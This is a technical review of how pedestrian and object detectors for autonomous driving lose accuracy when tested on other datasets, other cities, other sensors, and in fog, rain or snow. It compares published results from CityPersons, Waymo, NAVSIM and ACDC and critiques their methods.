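Hasan and colleagues also point out that, after training on CityPersons, the plain Faster R-CNN has a lower LAMR on Caltech than the adapted one, 17.6 against 21.1. But the adapted detector's scores of 46.9 and 21.1 match results that Zhang and colleagues published in 2017, apparently using Caltech's original labels. Switching to the corrected labels lowered the LAMR of one of their detectors from 10.3 to 5.8. If the 21.1 is the 2017 result, the two versions of Faster R-CNN were scored on different labels, and their scores can't be fairly compared.

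### Place against the amount and variety of training data

If recording location were the main cause, detectors trained on data from near the test location should do well and those trained on data from far away should do badly. This can be tested because Hasan and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN on three more datasets. EuroCity Persons (daytime images only) covers much the same part of the world as CityPersons. CrowdHuman contains web photographs, with almost 23 people per image. Wider Pedestrian combines street views with surveillance camera images.

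| Trained on | Distinct people | Tested on Caltech | Tested on CityPersons | Tested on EuroCity Persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 1,273 | 6.2 | 36.5 | no score |
| CityPersons | 19,238 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 17.4 |
| EuroCity Persons | 201,323 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| CrowdHuman | 339,565 | 3.4 | 15.1 | 17.9 |
| Wider Pedestrian | 287,131 | 3.2 | 16.0 | 16.1 |

The EuroCity Persons figure of 201,323 probably includes people in images outside the training set, but even half that number would be several times the CityPersons total.

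A detector trained on EuroCity Persons does about as well on CityPersons as one trained on CityPersons itself, with a LAMR of 10.9 compared with 11.2. The 0.3 gap is too small to interpret, since Hasan and colleagues report the baseline on EuroCity Persons as 6.6 in one place and 6.9 in another.

The two datasets come from the same region, which could explain this result but not that of the reverse test. A detector trained on CityPersons scores 17.4 on EuroCity Persons, a transfer loss of 10.5 points, although the distance between the cities is the same in both tests. EuroCity Persons contains most of what a detector needs for CityPersons, but not the reverse, because it has far more people and covers more countries and seasons. The difference is largest for people 50 to 75 pixels tall, for whom the detector trained on CityPersons has a LAMR of 40.5 and the one trained on EuroCity Persons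 has 12.6.

Detectors trained on the web and surveillance images in CrowdHuman and Wider Pedestrian score 17.9 and 16.1 on EuroCity Persons, close to the 17.4 from training on CityPersons. Nearly 20,000 people recorded from a car in the right region were about as useful for training as 300,000 from other kinds of picture.

Detectors trained on CrowdHuman and Wider Pedestrian reach LAMRs of 3.4 and 3.2 on Caltech, roughly half the 6.2 from training on Caltech's own images. The transfer loss is negative, at about −3 points. Caltech's training set is a weak local baseline because it shows so few different people, so the negative loss does not mean that web photographs resemble Los Angeles more closely than local images do.

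The number of people in a training set does not fully explain how well a detector transfers either. CrowdHuman has the most people, but a detector trained on it is 11 points behind the local baseline on EuroCity Persons and almost 4 points behind on CityPersons. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to CrowdHuman's images being unlike driving scenes. Their results suggest that a large and varied training set can make up for being collected elsewhere if the target dataset is easy, as Caltech is, but not if it is difficult and has plenty of good training data of its own.

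Results for partly hidden people suggest that crowding in the training data matters. The scores above leave out anyone less than 65% visible. On people in Caltech who are 20% to 65% visible, the Cascade R-CNN trained on Caltech has a LAMR of 55.3, against 28.8 when trained on CityPersons, 29.9 on EuroCity Persons and 32.3 on CrowdHuman. A Los Angeles team that cared about hidden pedestrians would have done much better with European data, presumably because Caltech contains few hidden people to learn from. For people 50 to 75 pixels tall, local data has a small advantage, with a LAMR of 7.4 against 9.8 for CityPersons and 11.2 for CrowdHuman.

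CSP's result when trained and tested on EuroCity Persons should be left out of any calculation of transfer loss. CSP, this time with an HRNet backbone, scores 19.4, while Cascade R-CNN scores 6.9. A gap this large is surprising because CSP is the better detector on CityPersons, at 9.4 against 11.2. CSP scores 19.6 on EuroCity Persons when trained on CityPersons and 19.8 when trained on CrowdHuman. Taken literally, these figures would mean that training on another dataset barely worsens CSP's score on EuroCity Persons.

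More probably, something limits CSP on EuroCity Persons whatever its training data. The training seems to have worked, because CSP trained on EuroCity Persons reaches 11.5 on CityPersons and 10.4 on Caltech. One possible cause is box shape. Annotators gave all boxes in Caltech and CityPersons the same proportions, but EuroCity Persons has no such rule. Hasan and colleagues mention fixed proportions as one of the assumptions in pedestrian detectors such as CSP. Box shape alone would not explain why CSP does so badly on small people, with a LAMR of 50.4. Hasan and colleagues do not discuss the result.

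### An earlier test with Karlsruhe

The large loss from Los Angeles to Germany was already visible in 2017, when Zhang and colleagues introduced CityPersons. They trained their adapted Faster R-CNN separately on Caltech, KITTI (Karlsruhe) and CityPersons, and tested each version on six datasets. The table gives each version's LAMR on the three training datasets and its mean over all six.

| Trained on | Tested on Caltech | Tested on KITTI | Tested on CityPersons | Mean of six test sets |
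|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 10.3 | 10.5 | 46.9 | 30.0 |
| KITTI | 46.9 | 8.4 | 51.2 | 38.0 |
| CityPersons | 21.2 | 8.7 | 12.8 | 21.0 |

Geographical distance is a poor guide to these losses. The detector trained on data from Los Angeles lost about 2 points when tested in Karlsruhe, but the one trained on data from Karlsruhe lost 37 points in Los Angeles and 38 in other cities in and near Germany.

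KITTI also doesn't fit the explanation based on distinct people. It contains 6,336 distinct people, five times as many as Caltech, but the detector trained on it performed worse on average. Each dataset was recorded in one city in one season, and each has about one person per image by Zhang and colleagues' count. Some other property of the KITTI recordings or labels must matter, but the experiment does not identify it.

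The detector also affects the result. Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests with ACF, an older method that relies on hand-designed image features. It lost 18 points from Caltech to KITTI, compared with 2 for Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN had been pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, so some of what it had learned about images came from neither city. CityPersons gave both methods their best mean score. Zhang and colleagues credit its size, its diversity and the quality of its boxes, but they tested only the last of these separately across datasets.

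### Transformers and large pre-trained detectors

All these detectors except ACF use convolutional networks, which build their features from small neighbouring patches of an image. Transformers, now common in object detection, can also relate distant parts of an image. Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Pedestrian Detection*, repeated the tests using Cascade R-CNN with a transformer backbone called Swin.

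| Trained on → tested on | HRNet score | HRNet transfer loss | Swin score | Swin transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech → CityPersons | 36.5 | 25.3 | 41.9 | 32.7 |
| CityPersons → Caltech | 8.8 | 2.6 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| CityPersons → EuroCity Persons | 17.4 | 10.5 | 14.8 | 10.3 |
| EuroCity Persons → CityPersons | 10.9 | −0.3 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| CrowdHuman → Caltech | 3.4 | −2.8 | 10.1 | 2.1 |

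Swin improved the local baselines on CityPersons and EuroCity Persons by 2.0 and 2.4 points, but it did not reliably narrow the gap between local detectors and those trained on another dataset. From CityPersons to EuroCity Persons, the gap barely changed because both detectors improved by almost the same amount. From Caltech to CityPersons, the gap grew by 7 points.

With a Swin backbone, training on CrowdHuman's web images no longer beats training on Caltech's own data when the detector is tested on Caltech. The advantage of web images on Caltech therefore depends on the detector as well as the images. The 2022 work suggests that transformers may overfit more easily than convolutional networks and that their training settings were less mature. Transformer training has had several years to improve since then, so the weakness may not persist.

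Small networks can lose more accuracy than large ones when tested on a different dataset. In 2020, Hasan and colleagues tested MobileNet, a backbone for devices with limited computing power. It scored 19.1 on CityPersons when trained on EuroCity Persons and 12.0 when trained on CityPersons itself (lower is better). HRNet, a larger backbone, lost nothing in the same transfer. An autonomous vehicle must run its detector in real time on its onboard computer, so results from a large backbone may understate the accuracy the vehicle's detector would lose.

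A newer transformer detector still loses much of its accuracy between driving datasets. In *Beyond Boundaries*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Deformable DETR on Cityscapes, which supplies the images in CityPersons, and tested it on the daytime part of BDD100K, a driving dataset from the United States. Person AP was 43.7, compared with 74.9 for a detector trained on BDD100K, a transfer loss of 31.2 points. AP and LAMR are different scales, so this loss cannot be compared with the ones above.

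The local detector was trained on 36,728 images and the imported one on 2,975, so here too the drop in AP reflects both the change of place and a twelvefold difference in training data. AP for cars fell by 30.9 points, almost exactly as much as for people, so clothing and other features specific to pedestrians are unlikely to be the main cause, although two classes can lose the same amount for different reasons.

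Open-vocabulary detectors learn from very large collections of images and text and find whatever object the user names, so they may need no training at the target site. Yao and colleagues used one, Grounding DINO, to help label images from the new site, but combined its boxes with those of another detector because such models often underperform when conditions change. For lidar, *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions* (2026) reports a gain of 9.4 points in mean AP on the Waymo Open Dataset over ViLGOD, an earlier open-vocabulary method. Most of the gain came from cyclists, and results for pedestrians were only competitive. Measuring the transfer loss for pedestrians would require comparing the method with a detector trained on Waymo's own pedestrian labels, rather than with another open-vocabulary method.

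In *Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection*, Pham, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how well a detector with broad pre-training works in an unseen city. They pre-trained RF-DETR, a transformer detector, on 40,000 traffic images from several public datasets, then trained it on images from the source city. The detector won a 2026 competition with a mean AP of 47.5, 24.3 points above the baseline. More pre-training images gave better results.

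The competition's images come from traffic surveillance rather than from cars, and its mean AP covers ten classes, most of them vehicles. The test set also mixes the source city with the new one. Pham and colleagues tuned network size and image resolution as well as pre-training, so the 24.3 points cannot be attributed to pre-training alone. The result makes it plausible that varied data help with a change of city, but it does not give a miss rate for people in front of a car.

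Local baselines have also kept improving. The best entry in the 2022 work scored 7.3 on the withheld test images of CityPersons (lower is better), compared with 13.0 for the adapted Faster R-CNN. The best entry on the withheld test images of EuroCity Persons scored 4.2, compared with 10.1 for an earlier Faster R-CNN. A newer detector may therefore miss fewer people in a foreign city than Cascade R-CNN did in 2020 and still have the same transfer loss.

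### Cameras, labels and detector settings

Datasets differ in more than location, and some of the other differences can change a detector's score by as much as the drop seen when it is tested on another city's dataset.

Image size is the easiest difference between the datasets to see. *Mean Height Aided Post-Processing for Pedestrian Detection* (2024) gives 480 by 640 pixels for Caltech and 1,024 by 2,048 for CityPersons, nearly seven times as many pixels. If both cameras had the same vertical field of view, a person at a given distance would be about twice as many pixels tall in a CityPersons image, so the same 50-pixel minimum height for a person would include people about twice as far away.

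Zhang and colleagues tuned their detector to the small pedestrians in Caltech, more than 70% of whom are 50 to 100 pixels tall. They chose the sizes of its candidate boxes from the heights of people in Caltech, enlarged the images and made three other changes. Together these lowered its LAMR on Caltech from 21.0 to 10.3. Heights in CityPersons are spread more evenly, so settings that suit Caltech may fit it badly. The detector could then score poorly on CityPersons because its box sizes are wrong, even if the network recognises German pedestrians well.

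Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of box-drawing rules by training two detectors on the same images. One was trained on boxes that enclosed only the visible part of each person, and the other on boxes that covered the whole body in fixed proportions. On Caltech, whose labels follow the second rule, the LAMR was 37.5 for the first detector and 26.9 for the second. This 10.6-point difference is larger than most of the transfer losses from CityPersons to Caltech, even though the cities, weather and pedestrians in the training images were the same.

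Annotators may also disagree about who is a pedestrian. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes*, Caltech's labels include a person in an enclosed walkway above the street and another who is sitting down. CityPersons puts sitting people in a separate category, and its evaluation ignores them. A detector that has learned one dataset's convention can score lower on the other without making an error that matters to a driver.

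Hasan and colleagues controlled some of these factors. They applied the same height and visibility limits to every dataset, replaced Caltech's original labels and used only daytime images from EuroCity Persons. When they compared CSP and Cascade R-CNN across the three driving datasets, they gave both detectors the same backbone. They did not equalise image size, camera or box-drawing rules, or reduce the larger training sets to the size of the smaller ones. These choices suit their main question, whether the ranking of detectors on one benchmark holds on another, but they do not separate the effect of place from the other differences between the datasets.

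Braun and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of location by comparing western and eastern cities within EuroCity Persons, where the transfer losses were only about 2 points. The loss from CityPersons to EuroCity Persons was 10.5 points. The two experiments used different detectors and test sets, so these figures are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that differences between datasets other than location account for much of the loss in cross-dataset tests.

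### Snow and rain in cross-dataset tests

These tests do not separate the effect of climate from other differences between the datasets. CityPersons covers more seasons than Caltech, so heavier clothing and weaker light may well contribute to Cascade R-CNN's loss of 25.3 points. But the people in CityPersons are also more often hidden, its images are larger, and Caltech has far fewer people to train on. Hasan and colleagues did not break down their scores by season or weather, and neither dataset includes snowfall or rain.

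The effect of climate can be larger than the total transfer loss, because a better training set can offset it. Suppose that unfamiliar winter clothing raised a detector's LAMR by 5 points, while a larger number of training examples lowered it by 6. The transfer loss would be −1, and the clothing would appear to do no harm. The near-zero loss from EuroCity Persons to CityPersons does not measure the effect of an unfamiliar season, because the training data already included all four.

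The 2022 paper by Hasan and colleagues includes photographs of people in snow in Germany and of people with hoods and umbrellas in the rain in the Netherlands, with the boxes that Cascade R-CNN drew around them. Hasan and colleagues chose these images to illustrate the detector's robustness. The images show that it can find people in such weather, but not how often it misses them.

Measuring the effect of weather on detection requires two sets of images that differ in little else. Yao and colleagues tested Deformable DETR on Foggy Cityscapes, which consists of the Cityscapes photographs with artificial fog added. On these foggy images, the detector trained on clear images had a person AP of 38.9, and one trained on foggy images had 52.9. The streets, cameras and people are the same in both sets, so the 14-point loss comes from the fog. The pedestrians also wear the same clothes, so the test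 cannot measure the effect of winter coats.

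## Moving between cities with the same vehicles and sensors

Testing with a single fleet avoids the changes in cameras and labelling rules that complicate cross-dataset tests. Constant sensors are especially important for detectors that locate objects in three dimensions. Many camera detectors use the position and angle of each camera to merge the images from around the car into a single overhead view. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *DA-BEV* that a change of cameras disturbs this merged view more than it disturbs the separate images.

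Lidar detectors also become much less accurate when the sensor changes. In *MS3D++* (2023), detectors moved to or from nuScenes had 61% to 88% lower AP for vehicles and pedestrians than detectors trained on the target dataset. Sun and colleagues count an average of 34,000 laser points per frame in nuScenes and 177,000 in the Waymo Open Dataset, so the outlines of people are much sparser or denser than those the detector was trained on. When they moved a detector between cities within the Waymo data, it lost only 3% to 38% of its APH.

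### San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View

Sun and colleagues split their data into a San Francisco set with 409 training scenes and a suburban set with 389 from Phoenix and Mountain View. Each scene lasts 20 seconds. They trained the same lidar detector, PointPillars, on each set and on both together, then tested all three versions on validation scenes from each place. The scores are APH (higher is better) and include difficult cases, such as people hit by five laser points or fewer.

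| Trained on | Pedestrians in San Francisco | Pedestrians in the suburbs | Vehicles in San Francisco | Vehicles in the suburbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 47.6 | 19.9 | 49.2 | 36.7 |
| Suburbs | 29.7 | 20.6 | 42.5 | 44.0 |
| Both | 46.0 | 25.7 | 50.3 | 45.3 |

A detector trained in the suburbs scores 17.9 points lower on San Francisco pedestrians than one trained in San Francisco, a 38% drop. In the opposite direction, the loss is only 0.7 points. For vehicles, the losses are similar in both directions, at 6.7 points when moving to San Francisco and 7.3 when moving to the suburbs.

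The paper's text gives the large pedestrian loss as 19.8 points and the two vehicle losses as 7.6 and 8.0. All three figures are larger than the differences between the scores in the paper's table, which is the better source because it gives the scores themselves.

Even the locally trained detector reaches only 20.6 on suburban pedestrians, partly because people are rare there, which lowers precision. San Francisco's validation scenes contain about 25 labelled pedestrians per frame and the suburban ones about 4.5. A detector that found 60% of pedestrians at both sites and produced five false alarms per frame would have a precision of 75% in San Francisco (15 of 20 boxes correct) but only about 35% in the suburbs (about 2.7 of 7.7). The San Francisco detector's fall from 47.6 at home to 19.9 in the suburbs therefore does not mean that it misses more than twice as many people.

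### A tenth as many pedestrians

Although the two training sets are similar in length, San Francisco's 2.0 million pedestrian boxes work out at about 24 per frame and the suburbs' 210,000 at fewer than 3. Sun and colleagues suggest that this shortage may explain the suburban detector's poor score in San Francisco. Another of their experiments allows a rough check. They trained PointPillars on random shares of all the training scenes, with these results:

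| Share of training scenes | Pedestrian AP | Pedestrian APH | Vehicle APH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39.5 | 27.7 | 28.9 |
| 30% | 45.7 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 50% | 50.3 | 40.4 | 45.8 |
| 100% | 53.0 | 43.0 | 49.4 |

A random tenth of the scenes should contain about 220,000 pedestrian boxes, nearly as many as the suburban set. Training on it lowers pedestrian APH from 43.0 to 27.7, a 36% loss, compared with 38% for the suburban detector in San Francisco. This comparison, which Sun and colleagues do not draw, suggests that having too few examples could cause a loss of this size even if San Francisco's streets and people were no harder for a suburban detector to recognise.

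The comparison is loose, however, because the data-size scores cover pedestrians from all three cities, and the paper identifies the scenes it used as the test set in the text but as the validation set in the caption. The caption is probably right, since the detector trained on all the data has a different APH, 45.1, on the test set.

A more serious problem is that a random tenth has only about 80 scenes, against 389 in the suburban set, and so fewer streets and backgrounds. That lowers scores regardless of the number of pedestrians. If both sets had the same number of scenes, having a tenth as many pedestrians might lower scores by less than 36%, and the difference in place would then have to account for more of the suburban detector's loss.

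Other scores suggest that place does matter. The San Francisco detector was trained on almost ten times as many pedestrians as the suburban one, yet scored slightly lower in the suburbs. Adding the suburban scenes to its training data raised its suburban score from 19.9 to 25.7, a gain of 29%, although they contributed only a tenth more pedestrians. By contrast, training on all scenes instead of half of them raised pedestrian APH by 6%. A modest number of local examples thus seems to improve detection more than its share of the data would suggest.

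Vehicles give further evidence because the two sites have more similar numbers of vehicle boxes (2.9 million in San Francisco and 1.9 million in the suburbs). The suburban detector lost 14% on San Francisco's vehicles, while halving the training data caused a loss of only 7%. The San Francisco detector lost 17% in the suburbs, even though it was trained on more examples.

The small number of pedestrians in the training data is therefore a likely cause of trouble for a team planning a move from a quiet suburb to a dense city, but probably not the only one. The experiment cannot separate the number of examples from crowding, because the suburban recordings contain few pedestrians per frame, and so the detector was also trained on few groups and few people hidden behind others. Training on 210,000 San Francisco pedestrians from 389 scenes would separate the two better than training on a random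 tenth does.

Sun and colleagues give their city results only in APH, so it is also unclear how much of the loss consists of missed people. Training on a tenth of the data lowered pedestrian AP by 25% and APH by 36%, which means that part of the fall in APH came from misjudged headings. If the city results follow the same pattern, the suburban detector's loss of AP in San Francisco would be nearer 25% than the 38% measured in APH.

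The experiment concerns crowding, the number of examples and the look of the streets. None of the three cities has snowy winters, so the experiment gives no evidence about cold weather or winter clothing.

### West and east within Europe

To compare western and eastern cities, Braun and colleagues built two sets with matching numbers of training pedestrians and similar seasons, weather, times of day and densities of people. The western set covers Basel, Dresden, Cologne, Nuremberg, Stuttgart, Ulm and Würzburg, and the eastern set covers Bratislava, Budapest, Ljubljana, Prague and Zagreb.

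To check whether the result depended on which recordings were used for testing, they cut the recordings into blocks of 10 to 30 minutes and divided these among training, validation and testing in 20 ways. For each division, they trained a new detector for each region. The table gives the mean LAMR (lower is better), with the standard deviation across the 20 divisions in brackets.

| Trained on | Tested in the west | Tested in the east |
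|---|---|---|
| West | 12.8 (1.3) | 11.2 (0.7) |
| East | 14.5 (2.4) | 9.2 (0.5) |
| Both | 12.4 (1.4) | 9.8 (0.8) |

Detectors trained on both regions avoided most of the transfer loss and came within 0.6 points of the local baseline in each.

Braun and colleagues compared the local and imported detectors on each test set with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences tend to go in one direction. The *p*-values were 0.0098 in the west and 0.0020 in the east, and Braun and colleagues conclude that a regional effect exists. But the 20 divisions reuse the same recordings from twelve cities, so they are not independent. The *p*-values are good evidence that the difference holds however these recordings are divided, but weaker evidence that it would hold for other cities in the same regions.

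The difference may also have little to do with region. Blocks from one city could be in both the training and the test data, so the local detector, unlike the imported one, had probably been trained on data from the city where it was tested, perhaps even from the same day. A detector trained in Prague and Zagreb might lose as much performance in Budapest as in Stuttgart. Testing this would require holding out one city at a time from the training data within each region.

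With these reservations, the best available estimate is that moving between fairly similar cities raises LAMR by about 2 points when crowding, weather and the number of examples are matched. This is much smaller than the 25-point loss from Los Angeles to Germany in the cross-dataset tests.

### Boston and Singapore

The two cities in nuScenes, Boston and Singapore, are less alike than those in the European experiment. Singapore is tropical and its traffic drives on the left, so junction layouts are reversed. In *BEVUDA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained BEVDepth, a camera detector that estimates distances to build a view from above, on recordings from Boston. In Singapore, it had a mean AP of 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing its backbone, ResNet-50, with the larger ResNet-101 did not change the score.

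The score is low, but it averages over all object classes, so it cannot show on its own how much the move worsened pedestrian detection.

*LiOn-XA* (2024) uses a better-balanced division of nuScenes, with 15,695 lidar scans from the United States and 15,364 from Singapore, although the number of pedestrians in them can still differ. The task is segmentation, which assigns a class, such as pedestrian, to every laser point. Of the Singapore scans, 9,665 are for training, so a baseline trained on Singapore data would have fewer scans to learn from than the American model.

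Jiang and colleagues test the opposite direction, from Singapore to Boston, and study a change of camera system in a separate experiment. Singapore is tropical and Boston has cold winters, but nuScenes has no category for snow. Pedestrian scores from these tests would combine differences in streets, traffic and clothing without showing how well a detector works in snow.

### When training and test scenes share streets

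A transfer loss is overstated if the local baseline is too high. This can happen when the training and test recordings come from the same streets, because a network can learn what a particular junction looks like as well as what people look like. Sun and colleagues took their final test scenes from a separate area but ran the city experiment on validation scenes. If those scenes share streets with the training scenes, part of the 17.9-point loss may reflect unfamiliar streets, and a detector trained in San Francisco would lose some accuracy in an unfamiliar part of San Francisco too.

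Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) examined this problem on two datasets in *Don't Test Where You Trained*. One was nuScenes, where they cite an overlap of about 85% in the usual split. They trained SparseDrive, a model that detects objects, maps the road and plans a path, on the usual split and on a geographically separate one. Its detection mAP over all classes was 22% lower with the separate split, at 0.328 compared with 0.418. Each version was tested on scenes from its own split, and the separate scenes may be harder, so the fall does not measure transfer loss.

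Mapping accuracy fell by 59%, much more than detection mAP. Memorisation of the training locations could explain the difference, since kerbs and crossings stay in place from one drive to the next while people and cars move. Some nuScenes object classes, such as traffic cones and barriers, can also stay in one spot for days. If memorisation caused much of the fall in detection mAP, pedestrians may have lost less than the average class.

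Poh and colleagues used the same test scenes for both splits when measuring driving scores. They used NAVSIM, a benchmark of recordings from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The models tested on it are end-to-end planners, which turn sensor data directly into a path for the next four seconds. The score runs from 0 to 100 and rises with progress, comfort and a safe distance from other road users. Collisions lower it sharply, and a path that leaves the road scores zero. In the usual split, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene.

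The team drew up a second split that assigns each district entirely to training, validation or testing. All four cities still appear in each part, but the overlap falls to 0.2%. They trained one version of each model on the usual split and another on the district split, then tested both on 7,941 scenes that neither version had trained on. Only the version trained on the usual split could have had training data from the same streets, recorded on other drives. Since the test scenes are identical, their difficulty cannot explain a difference in score.

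DiffusionDrive receives camera and lidar data, while Latent TransFuser (LTF) and DrivoR use only cameras. Ego-MLP receives only data on the car's own motion, so it cannot recognise a street.

| Model | Usual split | Separate split | Gap | Gap where a training drive had passed | Gap elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
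| DrivoR | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Scoring each version on its own test set would have hidden most of this difference. LTF's two versions differ by only 0.3 points when scored that way, but by 3.8 points on identical scenes.

Ego-MLP's gap of 1.5 points roughly indicates how much the different mix of training scenes matters without any memory of places. The last two columns are stronger evidence for memory. At 6,769 of the scenes, a training drive from the usual split had passed within 5 m in the same direction. Training on the usual split gave the models with sensors an advantage at those scenes but almost no advantage at the other 1,172, where LTF even did better when trained on the separate split. Poh and colleagues trace that exception to about ten drives in Singapore.

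The models' predicted maps are further evidence. About 65% of the map area was out of the cameras' sight or hidden in the lidar scan. DiffusionDrive trained on the usual split predicted the road there almost as accurately as in the visible area, with an IoU of 0.65 against 0.66. The version trained without data from those streets scored 0.48 out of sight and 0.54 in view. Since DiffusionDrive uses only the current frame, its accurate predictions of the road out of sight must have come from its training data.

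Leaving the road accounts for 3.9 points of DiffusionDrive's 6.0-point gap. Collisions on the road added about 1.4 points to the gap for both DiffusionDrive and LTF, 0.5 for Ego-MLP and nothing for DrivoR. These collisions are only weak evidence about missed pedestrians, because they involve all kinds of objects and a planner can also hit something it has detected.

### Leaving Pittsburgh out of the training data

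Removing a whole city from the training data should have a larger effect if models depend on data from that city. Poh and colleagues removed every Pittsburgh scene from the usual split, which left 91% of the training data. On Pittsburgh test scenes, DiffusionDrive's score fell from 85.8 to 75.0 and LTF's from 79.4 to 68.8, losses of about 11 points. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points. In the other cities all three lost less than one point, so the smaller training set cannot be the main reason for the drop in Pittsburgh.

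Familiarity with individual streets may explain much of this. In the comparison on identical scenes, the DiffusionDrive trained on the separate split had training data from other parts of Pittsburgh. It was still 16.1 points behind the usual version at Pittsburgh locations that were in the usual version's training data, but only 2.7 points behind elsewhere in the city. The two experiments use different scenes, so their losses cannot be subtracted from each other.

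In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) had earlier found the opposite. They removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data, which left about 80% of the data, and tested the model only in Pittsburgh. Its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. In a simulator, leaving out the two test towns changed the driving score only from 61.0 to 61.2. They concluded that memorised locations were unlikely to be the main reason for good scores.

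For their Pittsburgh test, Löwens and colleagues used NAVSIMv2, which has its own scoring formula and adds a second stage of computer-rendered views from positions off the recorded path, while Poh and colleagues used recorded scenes. When Poh and colleagues tried the first stage of NAVSIMv2, which also uses recorded scenes, DiffusionDrive lost 19.4 points and LTF lost 15.9, so the newer formula alone does not remove the drop.

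The rendered views seem the most likely reason for the disagreement, perhaps because a remembered route helps less when the car starts away from it. The choice of model is another possible explanation, because Poh and colleagues did not repeat the Pittsburgh test with DrivoR. It seems less likely because, on identical recorded scenes, the DrivoR version trained on the separate split scored 9.1 points lower than the usual version at Pittsburgh locations that the usual version had encountered in training. The 3.7-point rise could also be partly noise, since LTF's Pittsburgh loss ranged from 5.4 to 14.8 points depending on the random starting values used in training. Testing DrivoR without Pittsburgh on both the recorded and the rendered scenes would help to separate these explanations.

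Neither result measures how many pedestrians a model misses, and NAVSIM scores depend surprisingly little on detecting them. In their main experiment, Löwens and colleagues replaced DrivoR's camera images with stored features from earlier drives within 20 m. These features described the road but not anyone currently on it. The model scored 91.1 on the first version of NAVSIM, against 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor memory. The loss from removing cameras was small partly because the model drove more cautiously where traffic was usually dense, and partly because the car's initial speed and acceleration often showed that the human driver had already begun to brake. The gap was much wider in another simulator's safety tests with artificially inserted road users, where the model scored 28.1 from memory and 53.8 with cameras.

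## Snow, rain, cold and winter clothing

None of the single-fleet comparisons between cities tested a detector in snow. Winter can raise the miss rate because the sensors record less, the streets look different, or people dress differently. A team trying to reduce misses has to know which of these is responsible, since more training data helps much less when the sensors have recorded too little.

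### What changes in winter

A snowflake or a drop of spray close to the car can reflect enough of a lidar's laser pulse to register as a point in mid-air. Flakes farther away scatter light that would otherwise reach a pedestrian and return. A wet surface can reflect a pulse away from the sensor like a mirror, which leaves a hole in the scan. In a camera image, flakes cover small parts of a person, and fog lowers the contrast between the person and the background. Radar waves are thousands of times longer than a lidar's, so rain and snow scatter them less.

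Snow can also stick to the sensors. *Are We Ready for Snow-tonomous Driving?*, a presentation by Aksoy from Lund University, compares recordings that one car made 8.5 seconds apart in wet, sticky snow. In that time, the lidar scan and the front camera's image both became much worse, while the radar deteriorated more gradually. A car at 50 km/h covers about 118 m in 8.5 seconds. Snow on a sensor's cover stays in the same place from frame to frame, so the detector can miss every pedestrian in that direction until something clears it. A tracker that drops an object after one second without a detection can't keep track of pedestrians for that long.

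Snow also hides kerbs and road markings, and banks of cleared snow can hide an adult's legs or the whole of a small child. People walk in the road where nobody has cleared the pavement. A detector trained to find people against dark asphalt has to find them against white ground instead.

Clothing changes a person's outline. A hood hides the shape of the head and neck, and a padded coat widens the body and hides the waist. An umbrella can cover the head, which makes a person particularly hard to detect. Cold may also affect detection with thermal cameras, because the outside of a well-insulated coat stays close to air temperature.

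### Hard to sense, or unfamiliar

A detector trained in Phoenix may lack examples of pedestrians in snowsuits, even though a red snowsuit is easy to sense on a clear day. Snow covering the lens makes any pedestrian hard to sense, and training on more snowy recordings does not remove that difficulty.

The local baseline helps separate errors caused by unfamiliarity with snow from those caused by the difficulty of sensing people in it. Suppose a detector trained in dry weather misses 8% of people on dry streets and 30% on the same streets in snow. The same network trained on snowy recordings misses 12% in snow. The transfer loss is 18 percentage points, from 30% to 12%, and it comes from unfamiliarity because suitable training data removed it. The remaining 4 points, from 8% to 12%, are a rough estimate of how much harder people are to sense in snow.

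The accuracy of the estimate depends on the snowy training set. If that set is small, part of the remaining loss is still due to unfamiliarity. The two causes are also harder to separate in practice than in the example, because a network can learn to recognise a partly obscured person if enough of the outline is visible.

### The same Swiss roads in good and bad weather

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, recorded Swiss roads in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. They drove each route again in clear daylight and used GPS to match the images. Annotators labelled 4,006 of the bad-condition images, about 1,000 for each condition. Cityscapes also comes from central Europe, so Sakaridis and colleagues argue that testing a Cityscapes-trained network on these images separates the effect of visual conditions from that of location.

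The task is image segmentation, so the IoU for "person" measures the overlap between predicted and labelled pixels instead of boxes, and higher is better. It is not a miss rate, and one person close to the camera can affect the score more than several far away.

The table shows the person IoU, in percent, of two networks. One version of each was trained on Cityscapes and the other on 1,600 ACDC images covering all four conditions.

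| Condition | HRNet, Cityscapes | HRNet, ACDC | Gap | RefineNet, Cityscapes | RefineNet, ACDC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 28.3 | 63.2 | 34.9 | 27.4 | 52.6 | 25.2 |
| Night | 37.6 | 72.1 | 34.5 | 40.8 | 61.0 | 20.2 |
| Rain | 40.6 | 75.2 | 34.6 | 44.2 | 65.5 | 21.3 |
| Snow | 39.4 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 44.1 | 73.8 | 29.7 |

Snow produces the largest gap for both networks, but also the highest scores after training on ACDC. Most people in these snowy images were evidently visible enough to recognise, but the networks trained on Cityscapes had not learned to recognise them. Fog looks more like a sensing problem, since scores on people stay lowest in fog even with suitable training. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that fog combines low contrast with the small size of distant people in the image. But each condition has its own test scenes, so people may have been closer to the camera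 in the snowy ones.

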